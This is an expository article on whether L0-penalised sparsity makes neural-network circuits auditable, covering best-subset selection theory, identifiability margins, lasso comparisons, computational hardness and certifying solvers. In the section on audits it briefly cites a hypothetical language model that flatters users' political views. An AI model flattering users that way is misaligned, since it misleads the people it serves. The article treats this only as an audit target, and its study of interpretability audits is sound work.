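# Does L0-penalised sparsity make the internal circuits of neural networks auditable?

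## The L0 penalty, neural circuits and what an audit needs

L0-penalised sparsity means fitting a model with a fixed penalty for every nonzero parameter. Statisticians have used the idea since at least the 1960s to decide which variables belong in a regression, where it is called best-subset selection. Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed a practical version for neural networks in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017), aiming to make the networks faster and less prone to overfitting. Researchers at OpenAI later trained small language models with most of the connections held at zero. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes their "central research bet" that a network whose neurons each have only a few dozen connections may be simpler and easier to understand.

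If L0-penalised sparsity makes a neural network's circuits auditable, an outside inspector could examine the mechanism behind a behaviour as well as samples of the behaviour. The statistical case for L0 is strong in regression. How much of it applies to neural networks depends on what the penalty counts and what an inspector needs from the result.

### Counting nonzeros

The L0 norm of a vector $\beta$, written $\|\beta\|_0$, is the number of its nonzero entries, and the positions of those entries are its support. For $\beta = (0, 3, 0, -0.5, 0)$, the L0 norm is 2 and the support is the second and fourth positions. Doubling every entry would double a true norm but leaves the L0 norm at 2, which is why Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) call it a pseudo-norm in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*.

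In linear regression the model is $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$. Here $y$ holds the observations, each column of $X$ is a candidate variable, $\beta$ holds the coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The constrained form of the L0 problem sets a ceiling $k$ on the number of variables:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\beta\|_0 \le k.$$

The penalised form has a charge $\lambda$ for each nonzero coefficient in place of the ceiling:

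$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_0.$$

The two are not interchangeable. Suppose the smallest achievable error (the first term) is 10 with no variables, 9 with one and 2 with two, as can happen when a pair of variables explains a lot together but little separately. A ceiling of $k = 1$ returns the best single variable. No value of $\lambda$ does, because one variable beats none only if $\lambda$ is below 1, and beats two only if $\lambda$ is above 7. Bertsimas and colleagues note more generally that $k$ controls the level of sparsity exactly, while $\lambda$ has no clear correspondence to it.

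The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), two familiar tools of model selection, use L0 penalties with $\lambda$ already chosen. Both measure misfit as $-2$ times the log-likelihood and add a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 in AIC and $\log n$ in BIC, where $n$ is the number of observations. With a thousand observations, BIC adds about 6.9 per parameter, so it favours smaller models than AIC does.

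The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, 3.5 for the vector above. Penalising it gives the method statisticians call the lasso. The lasso also sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and it is much easier to compute because the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. But it shrinks the coefficients it keeps. With uncorrelated variables of unit length and $\lambda = 1$, a coefficient that ordinary least squares would put at 3 comes out at 2 under the L1 penalty and at 3 under the L0 penalty. A coefficient of 0.5 comes out at zero under both. The L0 penalty doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps because it is the same for every nonzero value, as Louizos and colleagues show in a plot of the penalties.

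Shrinkage can help prediction. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, found in simulations that best subset generally predicted better when the signal was strong relative to the noise, and the lasso when it was weak. Those results concern prediction, but L0 also matters for inspecting a model because it counts the items an inspector has to examine.

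### The parts of a network

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum to produce its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while activations change with every input. A weight of exactly zero is equivalent to a missing connection, so the L0 norm of a network's weights counts the connections that remain. Activation sparsity is a separate property, which means that only a few neurons are active on any one input, however many nonzero weights the network has.

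Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, transform the information at each token. Every layer computes its result from the stream and adds that result back in, so that after $L$ layers the stream is

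$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the token and each term in the sum is the output of one layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel between layers. They also pointed out that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation would generally alter the number of nonzero weights. In regression the coordinates come with the data (age, income, blood pressure); in the residual stream they are partly a matter of convention, and the L0 count depends on them.

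Researchers ablate a component by fixing its activation, usually at zero or at its average value, so that it no longer carries information about the input. They then measure how much of the behaviour remains. In OpenAI's technical paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) fixed activations at their average over the model's training text.

A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an article on vision models which argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. Researchers choose how fine the nodes are, so a node may be a whole attention layer or a single neuron. Gao and colleagues chose the finest nodes available, which are individual neurons, attention channels, and single coordinates of the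 residual stream where a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero entry in a weight matrix. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron with one input coordinate and one output coordinate, has three nodes and two edges. On this definition, the size of a circuit is an L0 count, as is the number of variables kept in variable selection.

In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and why a circuit made of such neurons can be small but still unreadable. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Researchers train auxiliary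 networks called sparse autoencoders to separate superposed concepts, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave them an equally sparse set of units.

### What would make a circuit auditable

Circuits could give auditors evidence that a model lacks a particular failure. An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can prove that the failure is absent. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding the model's internal computation provides evidence of absence. They give the example of a language model that may flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal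 or conservative, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of transcripts without it.

"Auditable" has no settled technical meaning for a circuit. The working definition here is that it passes five checks:

- Uniqueness: no other circuit of similar size accounts for the behaviour equally well.
- Certificate: there is a proven bound on how far the circuit can be from the best solution to the stated optimisation problem.
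- Stability: small changes to the data, the random seed or the settings leave the circuit as it was.
- Faithfulness: the circuit computes the behaviour in the way the whole network does.
- Readability: a person can say what each part does, and can test whether that is right.

The checks are separate hurdles. A method that returned the same ten neurons whatever the data would be perfectly stable and worthless.

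In optimisation, a certificate bounds how far a solution can be from the best one. As a best-subset solver runs, it tracks the error of the best subset found so far and a lower bound on the error of any subset of the permitted size. If the first is 10.2 and the second is 10.0, the solution's error is within 2 percent of the lowest possible, even if the user stops the solver early. Interpretability researchers also use the word for a guarantee of stability. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a circuit-finding method on many random subsamples of the example inputs, and keeps or excludes a component only when the runs agree strongly enough. Its theorem guarantees, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that those decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or swapped up to a set number of examples. The theorem does not bound how good the circuit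 is.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers, comes closest to an auditor's own list of requirements. It has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements; the authors expect greater assurance to require access to such things as weights and activations, or permission to modify the model. They don't ask for circuits by name, but they do ask that another auditor be able to reproduce the approach and verify the results. The uniqueness and stability of circuits both affect whether that is possible. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes to the input data or the settings yield vastly different circuits. If this happened in an audit, two teams could follow the same protocol and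 fail to confirm each other's results.

Faithfulness corresponds to what Brundage and colleagues call construct validity, the requirement that an evaluation measure what it claims to measure. Readability is loosely related to their demand that auditors give their reasoning for each conclusion. Their proposal includes nothing like the optimality certificate. The five checks also leave out most of what the proposal covers, namely information security, governance, the auditors' independence, and whether the model under examination is the one the company deploys. This last item matters particularly for sparse networks, because a circuit in a specially trained sparse model is primarily evidence about that model. The five checks therefore assess the quality of one piece of evidence, and an audit would need much more.

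### The argument by analogy

The argument that L0 sparsity should make circuits auditable can be set out in five premises. Its proponents don't usually state it in this form, and some would claim less.

1. A small true set exists: a few variables, or a few connections, do the work.
2. Minimising the L0 objective finds that set.
3. Training reaches that minimum.
4. The circuit that researchers extract is what the model uses.
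5. The circuit's parts have meanings that a person can check.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the statistical half of the argument, and uniqueness and the certificate depend on them. Premise 4 is faithfulness and premise 5 is readability, and these could hold even if an earlier premise fails. If training stops well short of the minimum, for example, tests might still show that a particular circuit is faithful and readable, but the evidence would come entirely from those tests and not from the theorems about best-subset selection.

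The word "true" in premise 1 means different things in the two fields. In regression it refers to the process that generated the data, which is assumed to involve only a few variables. A trained network has no such process behind its weights. The true set could be the parts that this network relies on for a task. Gao and colleagues describe superposition as the idea that an ordinary dense network approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled, sparse one, so the true set could also be the parts of that idealised network. A method might recover one of these sets and miss the other.

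Premise 2 is a theorem in regression, under conditions on the noise and on how clearly the true set outperforms its rivals. Premise 3 becomes harder to satisfy as networks grow. Each parameter can be in or out, so ten parameters allow 1,024 combinations, and a million allow a number about 300,000 digits long. Regression solvers can often rule out most combinations without trying them. Louizos and colleagues call the exact problem intractable for large networks, and they minimise a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero parameters. Gao and colleagues instead keep only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step.

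OpenAI's evidence for premise 4 is that, in its sparse models, a small circuit still performs its task when researchers remove the rest of the network, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit. Premise 5 is hardly an issue in regression, where the selected variables had names before anyone fitted the model. In a neural network, researchers have to establish what the parts mean, and Barez and colleagues allow that some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural human description.

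## What best-subset selection guarantees

*Best subset selection is robust against design dependence* (Guo, Zhu and Fan, 2021) reduces the main condition for best-subset selection to find the true variables in a linear regression to one number, which measures how well the closest wrong subset can approximate the right one.

### The identifiability margin

The model is the linear one introduced earlier, $y = X\beta^* + \varepsilon$, with stars marking the true values. It has $n$ observations and $p$ candidate variables, where $p$ may be far larger than $n$. The support of $\beta^*$, written $S^*$, has $s$ members. The noise terms are independent, with a scale of at most $\sigma$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The best-subset estimator picks the $k$ columns of $X$ that fit $y$ with the least squared error. We assume for now that the analyst knows $s$ and sets $k =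 s$.

A wrong subset usually explains some of the signal $X\beta^*$, because its columns correlate with the true ones. The part it can't explain, squared and averaged over the observations, is the price of using that subset before any noise enters. Guo and colleagues divide this price by the number of false variables in the subset, and define the identifiability margin as the lowest value among all wrong subsets of size $s$:

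$$\tau_* = \min_{S \ne S^*,\ |S|=s}\ \frac{\beta_{S^*\setminus S}^{*\top}\,\hat D(S)\,\beta^*_{S^*\setminus S}}{|S\setminus S^*|}.$$

Here $S^*\setminus S$ is the set of true variables that $S$ leaves out, and $\beta^*_{S^*\setminus S}$ holds their true coefficients. The matrix $\hat D(S)$ is the covariance of the residuals from regressing those variables on the columns in $S$. It is close to zero when the columns in $S$ can reconstruct the missing ones. The numerator is large when the omitted variables have large coefficients and the columns in $S$ cannot reconstruct them. The denominator is the number of false variables in $S$.

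The theorem of Guo and colleagues concerns a universal constant $C > 1$, whose value they don't give. For any $\xi > C$, if

$$\tau_* \ \ge\ (4\xi)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2\log p}{n},$$

then the best subset is exactly $S^*$, with probability at least $1 - 8s\,p^{-(\xi/C-1)}$. The $\log p$ is there because more candidates give wrong subsets more chances to fit the noise by luck. The number of subsets with $m$ false variables grows roughly as a power of $p$ proportional to $m$, which is why the margin is a price per false variable.

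The theorem is more useful for showing how the need for data scales than for planning a study. With one true variable among 1,000 candidates and a margin equal to $\sigma^2$, choosing $\xi = 2C$ keeps the failure probability below 1 percent. Since $C$ exceeds 1, the factor $(4\xi)^2$ exceeds 64, and the guarantee requires more than 440 observations. Far fewer may be enough in practice. The analyst also cannot compute the margin from the data, because it depends on $\beta^*$ and $S^*$, which the analyst is trying to learn.

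Guo and colleagues also prove a near-converse for normally distributed noise, which shows that some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that, for some true variable, replacing it with any single false variable worsens the fit by less than a smaller constant times $\sigma^2\log p/n$. Then best-subset selection misses the true support with high probability, provided enough of the false variables are not near copies of one another. Near copies fit the noise about equally well, so they count as fewer rivals. Roy, Tewari and Zhu (2023), in *Understanding Best Subset Selection*, build this into a sharper condition that also accounts for how widely the rival subsets differ.

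### One true variable and one rival

Suppose the true model contains a single variable with coefficient 1, and one false variable has correlation $r$ with it. Both variables have unit variance. Regressing the true variable on the false one leaves a residual variance of $1 - r^2$. Since the coefficient is 1 and there is one false variable, the margin is also $1 - r^2$. Adding unrelated variables would raise $\log p$ without changing the margin.

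The condition has $n$ in the denominator, so the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the margin. The last column below comes from directly calculating how often the rival fits better by chance, with 100 observations and noise of standard deviation 1.

| Correlation $r$ | Margin | Data needed, relative to $r = 0$ | Chance that the rival wins at $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | negligible |
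| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 times | 1 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 50 times | 24 percent |
| 1 | 0 | no amount suffices | exact tie |

The last row shows a different kind of failure from the others. Roy and colleagues show that when the margin is zero, some wrong subset generates exactly the same probability distribution for $y$ as the true subset, so more data can't distinguish the two.

Correlation reduces the identifiability margin only when it is between true and false variables. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 variables, two of them true, where the 98 false ones correlate strongly with each other and not at all with the true pair. Earlier conditions for L0 methods required an increasingly strong signal as the correlation among the 98 approached 1. The identifiability margin is unaffected, because the false variables can't substitute for the true ones, however similar they are to each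 other.

### Where the lasso fails and best subset does not

The lasso has a stricter requirement, which Zhao and Yu (2006) call the irrepresentable condition in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. If the true coefficients can have any signs, the absolute values of the coefficients in a regression of each irrelevant variable on the true ones must sum to less than 1. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is sufficient and almost necessary for the lasso to find the true set as data accumulate. With one true variable the sum is $|r|$, so the example above meets the condition even at $r = 0.99$.

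With several true variables, the lasso can fail where best-subset selection works. Suppose there are three true variables, uncorrelated with each other and each with coefficient 1, and one irrelevant variable that has correlation 0.4 with each of them. These correlations sum to 1.2, so no amount of data makes the lasso reliable. Each unit of coefficient on the irrelevant variable replaces 0.4 on each of the three true ones, which lowers the L1 penalty because the sum of absolute values falls by 0.2. The L0 penalty rises instead, because a fourth variable adds as much to it as any other. The identifiability margin is 0.76, compared with 1 if the irrelevant variable were uncorrelated with the true ones, and best-subset selection needs only about 1.3 times as much data as in that case.

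Guo and colleagues also saw a large gap between best-subset selection and the lasso in simulations. Their data had 690 observations and 1,000 candidate variables, 50 of them true, and they approximated best-subset selection with an iterative thresholding algorithm. In one setting where all pairs of variables were equally correlated, the algorithm still found a good share of the true variables while fewer than 10 percent of its selections were false. The lasso found almost none of them at the same rate of false selections.

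Best-subset selection doesn't always have an advantage over the lasso. Guo and colleagues construct four columns in which the first pair and the second pair each reproduce the signal exactly. Both pairs have an L0 count of 2, so best-subset selection has no basis for choosing between them. The lasso returns the first pair because its coefficients are smaller, summing to less than 1.42 against 2.41 for the second, but this is correct only if the first pair is the true one.

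### How much data any method needs

Some failures of best-subset selection are failures of the data, which no method could repair. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, separated the two for the easiest standard case, with independent, normally distributed columns, noise of variance 1 and a known number of true variables. Let $b$ be the smallest nonzero coefficient in absolute value. Provided $(n-s)b^2$ grows without limit, best-subset selection recovers the support reliably in large samples if, for some constant $C$,

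$$n > C\,\max\left\{\, s\log(p/s),\ \frac{\log(p-s)}{b^2}\right\}.$$

Every method fails, however long it runs, if $n$ is below another constant times $\log(p/s)/b^2$. Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, sharpened this lower bound and extended it to columns that are not normally distributed. They stress that difficulty depends on the smallest coefficient rather than the total strength of the signal, because nine very large coefficients do not help find a tenth that is tiny. With 1,000 candidates and 10 true variables, their lower bound is about 1,190 observations if the smallest coefficient is 0.1, and about 4,730 if it is 0.05.

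With equal coefficients, the change from failure to success can be abrupt. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, assumed that every true coefficient is 1, that the columns are independent and normal, that the signal is strong relative to the noise, and that $s$ is somewhat smaller than $\sqrt p$. They found a critical sample size,

$$n^* = \frac{2s\log(p/s)}{\log(1+s/\sigma^2)}.$$

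Identifying one subset among all those of size $s$ takes about $s\log(p/s)$ units of information, and each observation supplies at most $\tfrac12\log(1+s/\sigma^2)$ of them. The critical sample size $n^*$ is the ratio of the two, which is about 82 for 20 true variables among 10,000 with $\sigma = 1$. In the limit of large problems, slightly more than $n^*$ observations are enough to recover almost the whole support, but with slightly fewer, no method can recover even a small fixed fraction of it. Best-subset selection would still return 20 variables in that case, and an analyst couldn't tell from the count that nearly all of them were wrong.

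*The Price of Sparsity* (Chaabouni and Gamarnik, 2025) places a second, higher threshold at $2s\log(p-s)$ observations, where the lasso begins to succeed. In the same example, that is about 368. Between 82 and 368 observations, the exact L0 solution contains the answer and the lasso is not guaranteed to find it, but researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can find it in that range either. With independent columns, then, L0's statistical advantage is greatest where the computation is hardest. When the coefficients are weak, L0 may have little advantage. Wang and colleagues show that if the smallest squared coefficient is of order $1/s$, the lasso needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible method.

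These thresholds apply to idealised data. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection* (2026) states that the sample sizes needed for variable selection in general are much less well understood than those for other kinds of sparse recovery.

### Weak signals

Real data often fall outside these limits. Hastie and colleagues measure signal strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. At a ratio of 1, even the true model would explain only half the variance of $y$. They consider a ratio that high rare in noisy observational data and suggest that 0.25, at which the true model would explain 20 percent of the variance, may be more typical. Bertsimas and colleagues had run their favourable simulations at ratios between about 2 and 10.

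The medium-sized problem in the simulations by Hastie and colleagues has 500 observations, 100 candidates and 5 true variables. If the columns are uncorrelated and the true coefficients are equal, the margin at a ratio of 0.25 is $0.05\sigma^2$, so the guarantee of Guo and colleagues cannot apply below about 1,470 observations. The lower bound of Wang and colleagues rules out reliable recovery only below about 160, so neither result settles whether 500 observations are enough for reliable recovery. In another problem from Hastie and colleagues, with 50 observations and 1,000 candidates, the lower bound is about 260, so no method could recover the support reliably.

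In the medium problem, with moderately correlated columns, best subset began to predict better than the lasso at a ratio of about 0.42. In a smaller problem, with 100 observations and 10 candidates, it did so at about 1.22. With 1,000 candidates, it often did not overtake the lasso even at a ratio of 6, although Hastie and colleagues caution that their three-minute limit on the solver may have held it back. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) reports the same pattern. Predicting better when signals are weak does not make the lasso better at identifying variables, since in the two smaller problems it predicted well with many more variables than the true model contains.

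### The wrong subset size

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows $s$. In *On sure early selection of the best subset*, Zhu and Wu (2022) point out that analysts often don't, and they consider exact recovery too ambitious for most real problems. Leaving out a relevant variable has different consequences from including an irrelevant one.

If $k$ is larger than $s$, the selection must include false variables, but it can still include all the true ones. Guo and colleagues prove that it does under the same kind of margin condition, except that the margin is now a minimum over larger subsets, which can approximate the signal more closely. Suppose the true model has one variable, and two false variables each have a correlation of 0.7 with it and zero with each other. At $k = 1$ the margin is 0.51. At $k = 2$ the two false variables together explain 98 percent of the true one, and dividing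 the remaining 0.02 between them gives a margin of 0.01. Overestimating the size by one therefore raises the data requirement about fifty-fold.

Setting $k$ too small can be worse. Suppose the true model contains two uncorrelated variables, each with coefficient 1, and a false variable has correlation 0.7 with both. Either true variable alone explains 1 of the signal's variance of 2, while the false one alone explains 1.96. At $k = 1$, best-subset selection therefore returns the false variable, and more data make this error more certain. At $k = 2$, given enough data, it returns the true pair. Zhu and Wu derive the condition under which an undersized subset contains no false variables, and show that it is stricter than the condition for exact recovery at the right size. Anyone who keeps a model small so that people can read it therefore risks selecting, for example, three variables that do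 not all belong to the correct subset of ten.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee rests on the following assumptions, apart from the size of the margin:

- The average of $y$ is a linear function of the columns. Hastie and colleagues note that recovering the true variables requires this, whereas predictive accuracy remains meaningful without it.
- All coefficients outside the true set are exactly zero. If a hundred variables each have a small effect, there is no small true set to find.
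- Every true variable is among the measured columns, and the columns have fixed identities. If the data lack a true variable, the best subset may contain stand-ins for it.
- The noise is independent across observations and unrelated to the columns, with no heavy tails.
- The analyst knows the number of true variables.

Standard goodness-of-fit tests can miss substantial nonlinearity. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) simulated a seven-dimensional regression with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the tests did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

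If the true relationship isn't sparse and linear, $S^*$ doesn't exist, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the selected variables. Best-subset selection still returns a $k$-variable linear model, and a solver can still prove that no other subset of that size fits the dataset better. The model may predict well, but conclusions drawn from it are, in Breiman's words, "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

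Breiman argues that many subsets of variables can fit almost as well as the best one. Choosing the best five-variable regression from 30 candidates means comparing about 140,000 subsets. Breiman gives three possible equations whose errors are within 1 percent of each other. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one. According to Breiman, there are generally many equations this close to the best, and they differ on which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts, and also found it in a small neural network, where 100 training runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

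The example and the theorem are compatible. Suppose one of the three equations were true, and a rival with five false variables fitted 1 percent worse because of the signal, not by luck. The margin would then be at most about $0.002\sigma^2$, so the guarantee of Guo and colleagues could not apply with fewer than about 27,000 observations.

The theorem also covers near-best subsets. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if the margin exceeds the earlier requirement by a factor of $1/(1-\eta)^2$, then with high probability the true subset is the only one whose squared error is within $n\eta\tau_*$ of the minimum. A solver can therefore stop slightly short of the optimum without losing the guarantee. If many quite different subsets have almost the same error, that suggests that the margin is too small or that there is no true subset. But finding one subset with clearly the lowest error doesn't prove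 that the model is linear or that the columns are the right ones.

Near-ties also make the selection unstable. Hastie and colleagues explain that, with a fixed subset size, the fitted values jump whenever a change in $y$ makes a different subset the best one, whereas the lasso's fitted values change continuously. Breiman warns that an analyst who cuts a model from 15 variables to 4, then changes the data slightly and selects again, will very possibly get a different four. One remedy is to average many such models. In a study of toxic chemicals that Breiman cites, the averaged model was more stable than a single four-variable model and more accurate on new data. But the average generally depends on more than four variables, so the analyst loses the short list that was the reason for using an L0 method.

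## Finding the best subset and proving it is best

The guarantees for best-subset selection apply to the subset with the lowest error, or to one very close to it, and someone still has to find that subset. In Breiman's example, choosing 5 variables from 30 allows exactly

$$\binom{30}{5}=\frac{30\cdot 29\cdot 28\cdot 27\cdot 26}{5\cdot 4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 1}=142{,}506$$

subsets, which a computer can easily fit one by one. Choosing 10 from 1,000 allows about $2.6\times10^{23}$. At a million fits per second, trying them all would take roughly 8 billion years.

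### Why no shortcut works on every dataset

Finding the best subset is NP-hard. If a method could always do it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

The proof in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) starts from a covering puzzle, which is to choose from a collection of three-element sets so that each of $m$ elements is in exactly one chosen set. In a simplified version of the argument, each set becomes a column of $X$, with ones in the rows of its three elements and zeros elsewhere, and $y$ is a column of ones. A perfect fit with $m/3$ variables requires $m/3$ sets that don't overlap, which solve the puzzle.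 A fast method for the regression would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Finding an approximately best subset is also hard. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) shows that it is NP-hard to get within a constant factor of the lowest error, even if the subset can include a constant factor more variables. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion under a standard complexity hypothesis, even for data that some small subset of variables fits perfectly.

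Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021), in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression*, ask whether any method can do substantially better than trying every subset. For squared error, they show that none can if any one of several conjectures holds, including one about finding cliques in weighted graphs. For some other measures of error, they assume the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that result has lost its support. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI announced a refutation of the ordinary hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another a day later.

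The refutation doesn't affect the NP-hardness results or help solvers in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

These results all concern the worst case. A solver can still be fast on a particular dataset, and modern solvers exploit this.

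### Branch and bound

Bertsimas and colleagues turn best-subset selection into a mixed-integer problem, which combines ordinary numbers with yes-or-no choices. Each candidate gets a binary variable $z_j$ that is 1 if the model may use it and 0 otherwise:

$$\min_{\beta,\,z}\ \tfrac12\|y-X\beta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad -Mz_j\le\beta_j\le Mz_j,\quad z_j\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_j z_j\le k.$$

The coefficient must be zero when $z_j=0$ and can take any value between $-M$ and $M$ when $z_j=1$, where $M$ is a constant the analyst sets.

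The solver's upper bound is the error of the best subset it has found so far. For the lower bound, it solves a relaxed problem in which each $z_j$ can take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxed problem allows every solution the original allows, so its minimum can't be higher. It is also convex, so the solver can find that minimum reliably.

At first the two bounds are usually far apart. The solver picks a variable, such as income, and splits the problem into one branch that excludes income and one that includes it. If the best subset so far has an error of 10.2, and the lower bound for the branch without income is 11, no subset in that branch can beat it. When choosing 5 variables from 30, this eliminates 118,755 subsets and leaves 23,751. The solver keeps splitting the branches that remain. The lowest of their lower bounds is a lower bound for the whole problem, and the solver stops when the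 gap between it and the upper bound is small enough.

If $M$ is smaller than the largest coefficient in the true optimum, the solver excludes that optimum and certifies the best of the remaining solutions. If $M$ is much too large, the lower bounds are weak. With $M=10$, for instance, a coefficient of 1 needs only $z_j=0.1$, so the relaxed problem can use ten such variables even when $k=1$. Bertsimas and colleagues derive safe values of $M$ for some cases, but they also suggest multiplying the largest coefficient in a good solution by a number such as 1.5, which doesn't guarantee that $M$ is large enough. An auditor who sees a gap of zero should therefore ask how the analyst chose $M$.

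Newer solvers get stronger lower bounds by adding a ridge penalty, $\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2$, to the objective. In the relaxed problem they replace it with $\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2/z_j$. This makes no difference when $z_j=1$, but at $z_j=0.1$ the penalty is ten times as large, so spreading the allowance over many variables incurs a larger penalty. The resulting certificate applies to the objective with the ridge penalty included, not to squared error alone.

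Solvers usually minimise the relaxed problem only approximately, so the value they reach is slightly too high to be a valid lower bound. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, developed a fast way to solve the relaxed problem and bound its minimum from below. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, extended this work from the first node of the search tree to every node. They calculate a companion "dual" value that never exceeds the relaxed minimum, and prove that this value converges quickly.

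### How large a problem solvers can certify

When Bertsimas and colleagues published their work, the standard statistical packages could handle about 30 candidate variables. They estimated that better software and hardware had together made mixed-integer solvers 200 billion times faster since the early 1990s, and they found subsets and proved them optimal in minutes for problems with hundreds of candidates. With one or two thousand candidates and at most 100 observations, they found near-optimal subsets in minutes but needed hours to prove optimality.

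Solvers from 2026 run much of the work on graphics processors and go much further. The solver in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) can process many branches of the tree at once. The table gives examples of certified problems. The times for Liu and colleagues are for ordinary processors.

| Source and data | Observations | Candidates | Variables in the model | Time | Gap at which the solver stops |
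|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsimas and colleagues, diabetes | 350 | 64 | 6 | 10–20 minutes | optimality proved |
| Liu and colleagues, bank customers | 4,459 | 4,735 | 9 | 51 minutes | 0.0001 percent |
| Liu and colleagues, drug discovery | 2,300 | 89,989 | 25 | 10 minutes | 0.0001 percent |
| Lucas and colleagues, simulated | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 4 minutes | 1 percent |

The number of possible subsets in the drug-discovery problem has 99 digits, yet the solver needed only 167 nodes. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In the bank data, raising the maximum number of variables from 6 to 9 increased the time from 6 minutes to 51, and at 10 variables the solver reached its two-hour limit with a gap of 0.01 percent.

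Noise matters as well. Lucas and colleagues ran simulations with 30,000 candidates and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5. With 10,000 observations, their solver reached a 1 percent gap in 80 seconds. With 3,000 observations, it had not reached that gap after four hours and more than 100,000 nodes. Presumably, more data made it clearer that the rival subsets fitted worse, so the solver could discard them sooner.

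The simulations were also favourable because Lucas and colleagues chose the L0 penalty that best reproduced the true support, which nobody can do with real data. When they cut the penalty to a twentieth of that value, the solver again failed to reach a 1 percent gap in four hours.

### Fast methods without a certificate

Finding a good subset usually takes much less time than proving that it is the best. In the diabetes example, the solver of Bertsimas and colleagues found the optimal subset within a few seconds, then took another 10 to 20 minutes to prove it was optimal. When faster methods produce the subsets, "only a solver bound certifies their global gap" (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

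Iterative hard thresholding, one such method, adjusts all the coefficients a little in the direction that reduces the error, keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero, and repeats. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the error never rises and that, under mild conditions, the method settles on a support and reaches a stationary point, where another step would change nothing. That point may be far from the optimum. On the diabetes data with $k=9$, the best of fifty random starts of a variant had an error 13 percent above the lowest they found by any method. It was still a useful starting point for the solver, which found the better subset in under six minutes.

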